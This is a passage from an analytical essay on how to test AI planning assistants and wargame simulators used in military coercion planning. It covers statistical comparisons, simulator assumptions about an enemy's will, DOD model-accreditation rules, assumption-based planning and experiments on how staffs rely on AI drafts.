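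Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool recommends cost imposition in 30 runs out of 100 without the manual and 45 out of 100 with it. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 13 points

so a gap of 15 points is probably real, but only just. With 400 runs of each kind the margin would fall to about 7 points. Testers can buy precision here in a way that students of past wars cannot, since another run costs almost nothing. But all those runs concern one island, so the tester needs many different disputes before claiming anything about the tool in general.

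If removing the manual doesn't change the tool's output, the tool may not be using the manual, or may have already learned the same ideas in training. For a model trained further on military text, such as the Army's TRACLM, testers can make a more direct comparison with the original model.

Tests should also vary the commander's guidance. If the tool produces plans for breaking the enemy's will only when the commander asks for them, the theory came from the commander.

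### Changing one assumption in a simulator

Simulators sometimes contain a number that stands for will. In an invented example, the neighbor's will starts at 100, and its government gives in when will reaches 40. The time this takes depends only on how much will the bombing removes each day, after allowing for any recovery:

days to collapse = (100 − 40) / net daily loss

The attacker has enough bombs for 45 days.

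| Assumed net daily loss of will | Collapse | Result with 45 days of bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | Day 30 | The plan works |
| 1 point | Day 60 | The bombs run out first |
| None, because anger and repairs make up the loss | Never | The plan fails |
| 2 points on the first day, then 5% less each day | Never (will levels off at 60) | The plan fails |

The aircraft, targets and bombs are the same in all four rows. The plan succeeds only if the net loss averages at least 1.33 points a day (60 / 45). A report on the simulation should give that figure beside the result so that a commander can ask what evidence supports it.

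The last row roughly follows the pattern in Germany's bombed towns, where light bombing lowered morale and much heavier bombing lowered it little further. After five days, will is at 90 in the first row and 91 in the last, so early reports of falling morale would fit a quick victory and an endless campaign almost equally well.

An analyst should run the simulator across the whole range of plausible values, but must not treat the share of successful runs as a probability. If a plan works in 70% of runs, that figure depends partly on the range the analyst chose. The analyst should test the designer's collapse point of 40 in the same way, along with the casualty breakpoints in older battle simulations.

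When a language model plays the enemy, a tester may have no number to change. The Air Force's Niewood, whom Losey quoted on using AI to build personas of commanders, expects simulations to move in that direction. The tester could instead write several personas of the neighbor's president, including one who expects to be shot for conceding and one who would welcome an excuse to withdraw. If the plan succeeds against only one of them, the choice of persona has decided the outcome.

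### Games in which every player is an AI

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as wargames, though they accept that the games can reveal how the models behave. They argue that a wargame is a way of studying how people decide under pressure and with incomplete information. Replacing the people with models turns it into a search for the best move, which they call a category error, because the results are data about language models. The debrief is an essential part of a human game because players can explain why they acted as they did, which analysts can't easily learn from a model.

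Panda and Reddie also suggest why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy deal mostly with threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a war or tolerating defeat. Governments also exaggerate their resolve in public, because deterrence requires it, while officials voice their doubts in private, so those doubts never become training text. This is a plausible explanation for why Payne's simulated leaders never conceded anything, though Panda and Reddie admit that reasoning about how models weigh such material is very uncertain.

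Their objection is right about what a game between models can prove on its own. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer a person to a model in the enemy's role, because human games have a similar weakness. An American officer playing the neighbor's president is also only a stand-in. In GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by Congress's audit office, defense officials said that wargames are not predictive and that nobody should justify a major decision with a single one. A model whose forecasts had held up in a vignette test might represent a foreign government as well as that officer does, though nobody has yet shown this.

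Panda and Reddie do see a role for language models in writing scenarios, analyzing debriefs and helping umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible. The last use needs the most care because of the problem of inherited theories. An umpire who asks whether a blackout could plausibly make a government withdraw is asking the model for a theory of victory, and the human players will then treat its answer as a fact of the game.

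Running the same game many times would help. CGSR (2026), a reading list from a research center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that games can build knowledge about which courses of action work if designers follow the scientific method, but that few have.

### The department's own rules for models

The US military already requires checks on any model or simulation that supports its decisions. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2024, each one must be verified, validated and accredited (DOD, 2024). Verification checks that the software does what its designers intended. Validation checks how accurately it represents the real world for a particular purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that it is acceptable for that purpose. The people responsible must record the version they tested, the intended use, the assumptions and the limitations.

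Tying approval to a stated purpose is useful because a simulator may be valid for one prediction and not another. An office might properly accredit it to predict how long the neighbor's power would stay off, but using it to predict a withdrawal would need separate validation. Recording the version also matters, because companies replace commercial models every few months.

The instruction has three gaps. It makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how models represent foreign "forces and capabilities", a phrase that covers missiles but may not cover a government's willingness to concede. It also calls for comparison with reference data. The department can get such data for missiles from test firings, but the nearest equivalent for political will is a contested list of a few dozen wars. Finally, the department defines a model as a representation of some system or process.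 A simulated president fits that definition, but an assistant that only drafts plans may not, so a command could reasonably decide that the rules don't apply to the assistant.

The department also lets its offices adjust the effort to the importance and risk of each use. This is sensible, but it leaves them to decide whether a planning assistant is important. A separate manual, DOD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations in operational and live-fire testing, which measures how equipment performs.

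### Writing down what has to be true

Planners can look for hidden beliefs in an existing plan without testing any software. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* sets out a method for this. Planners list the plan's assumptions and pick out those that are both vulnerable to events and "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them. For each of these, they choose signposts (warning signs that the assumption is failing), shaping actions to help it hold, and hedging actions to prepare for its failure.

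The load-bearing and vulnerable assumption in a plan to black out the neighbor's capital is that the government would rather leave the island than live with the blackout. A signpost might be that four weeks pass without any offer to talk. A shaping action might be a private, credible promise to stop the bombing when the garrison leaves. NSI lists trust in such promises among the conditions for coercion to work, and a tool that drafts only strikes will leave them out. A hedging action would be to keep a landing force ready.

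The signpost, a date set in advance by which results should appear, does the most to correct a bad theory. Air Force doctrine advises patience when strategic attacks show no results, but a staff that wrote down "four weeks" before the first strike will find it harder to keep extending the campaign.

Dewar's best military example dates from 1987, when the method revealed that proposed doctrine assumed, without saying so, that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The planners changed the doctrine to address that lead explicitly. Dewar concedes that the surprises the method has prevented are hard to count, so the evidence that it works consists mostly of such stories. The publisher's summary of RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) adds that surprises often come from assumptions an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

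A language model could draft the list of assumptions in seconds, and it might well catch one that a tired staff had missed. But its fluent prose can also present an assumption as a fact, as in "the blackout will put pressure on the regime". Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes the distinction in joint doctrine between a fact, which planners know to be true, and an assumption, which is a supposition. Staffs could require the tool to mark every causal claim in a draft as a fact or an assumption.

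Leaders may keep an assumption even after it has been exposed. Trump approved the war with Iran although his advisers doubted that the popular uprising the plan relied on would happen.

### Testing the staff and the tool together

A tool's draft matters only if officers adopt it. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the Army War College in which one team could use Donovan, running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the organizers allowed it. About half an hour into play, the players noticed that the plan ignored limits on resources. Even then, one of them deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay."

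In another exercise that month, however, students drafting a response to a Chinese cyberattack ended with a proposal far less aggressive than the model's first suggestion. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model is now old, so the two cases show only that staffs sometimes stick to a machine's plan and sometimes abandon it.

Chapa and Cantu's *Human-Machine Planning* (2025) reports on four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College. Students used a language model most during mission analysis and less in the later steps, when staffs develop and compare courses of action. This suggests that a tool would influence how a staff understands the problem more than which plan it chooses. Students also used the model more readily outside their own specialties. An artillery officer may immediately spot an error in a table of firing ranges, but very few officers specialize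 in why governments concede, so they may be more inclined to trust the tool on that subject.

Planners at US Forces Japan make the best case that AI can expose bad assumptions. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how the headquarters used Claude through Maven, and other models through a service called Ask Sage, while planning its own transformation. The models kept producing tidy accounts of the command's purpose. Each was defensible but failed at a different point, usually because it put one of the command's roles above the others. New versions took so little effort to produce that the planners could compare many of them. They concluded that no single account was adequate and advised the commander to accept three separate roles.

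Denzel recommends showing commanders several such framings and where each one fails. For the island, a staff could use the model's fluency to test its plans by asking for five, one for each of the RAND theories, and writing under each what would have to be true for it to work.

The evidence for this is one planner's account of work on a headquarters' roles, which is a different problem from defeating an enemy. The planners also looked for places where the doctrine didn't fit. Denzel has seen other staffs accept coherent AI recommendations in place of a decision, and warns that a model will apply doctrine so neatly that nobody notices where it doesn't fit. The same tool can therefore expose a weak theory or hide it, depending on whether the staff questions its drafts.

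An experiment could measure how often each happens. Before seeing any software, every officer writes down the probability that a blackout would make the neighbor withdraw. Half the teams then receive an AI draft built on the blackout, and half receive one built on sinking the supply ships. If the final plans follow the drafts, even in teams whose members started with the opposite view, the tool has changed the plans. A third group without a draft would show what officers do unaided. A fourth could write its own theory of victory before opening the software, since Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think a problem through first. The experiment would suit the headquarters that Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to make a testbed for AI-assisted staffs.

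Red teams, groups whose job is to argue the enemy's side or attack the plan, need testing as well. Chapa and Cantu suggest set checkpoints at which staffs must use AI to test their assumptions, and Panda and Reddie think models could help red teams anticipate an adversary's responses. But a model that wrote the plan may miss the plan's faulty assumptions when it reviews them. Organizers could plant a known bad assumption in a series of plans and count how often it is found by a human red team, by the model that wrote the plan and by a different model. According to GAO, wargamers also disagree about who should play the enemy, since intelligence analysts know the adversary but may lack the experience to plan realistically on its behalf.

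### Who could run the tests

Much of this testing doesn't require classified information. Anyone can ask a commercial model for plans to recover an invented island, and the Air Force kept the classification of the DASH series low so that allies could take part. But outsiders can't test the version whose plans might reach a commander, which runs on a secret network with its own instructions, document library and simulators.

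The department's choice of tester involves a tradeoff between access to classified data and independence. Officials told GAO that external organizations often struggle to get this data, which makes their games less realistic. They also said that contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor. One command suspected an aerospace company of using a wargame to promote systems it was selling. Officials prefer government-owned software because they can see how it works.

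Planning software worsens this conflict because one product may both draft a plan and wargame it, as the Defense Innovation Unit intended Thunderforge to do. One of Thunderforge's first users, Indo-Pacific Command, told GAO that it relied almost entirely on contractors and federally funded research centers to run its wargames. Someone other than the vendor should also check the simulator.

The research centers are better placed because they hold clearances and, according to GAO, can refuse work when a sponsor compromises their objectivity. The Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory told GAO that they can resist pressure because they are outside their sponsors' chain of command. Either kind of institution could run the tests on the classified system while outside researchers ran the same tests on the public model and published the method. The Defense Intelligence Agency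 could supply the descriptions of foreign governments, although its formal authority over models of foreign forces may not extend to governments.

Only summary figures would need to be published, such as how far a manual shifted the recommended plans or the daily loss of will built into a simulator. As a precedent, the Marine Corps planned in 2022 to publish unclassified versions of its main wargame reports within 90 days.

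The department has had difficulty sharing wargame results internally. GAO found records scattered across unconnected systems, and some of the services' wargaming officials didn't know that a central repository existed. GAO made ten recommendations, including a common approach to wargame data, and the department agreed with all of them. The Navy, Air Force and Space Force have each carried out one, on training for wargamers. The other seven remain open, and as of December 2025 the department had given GAO no update on them.
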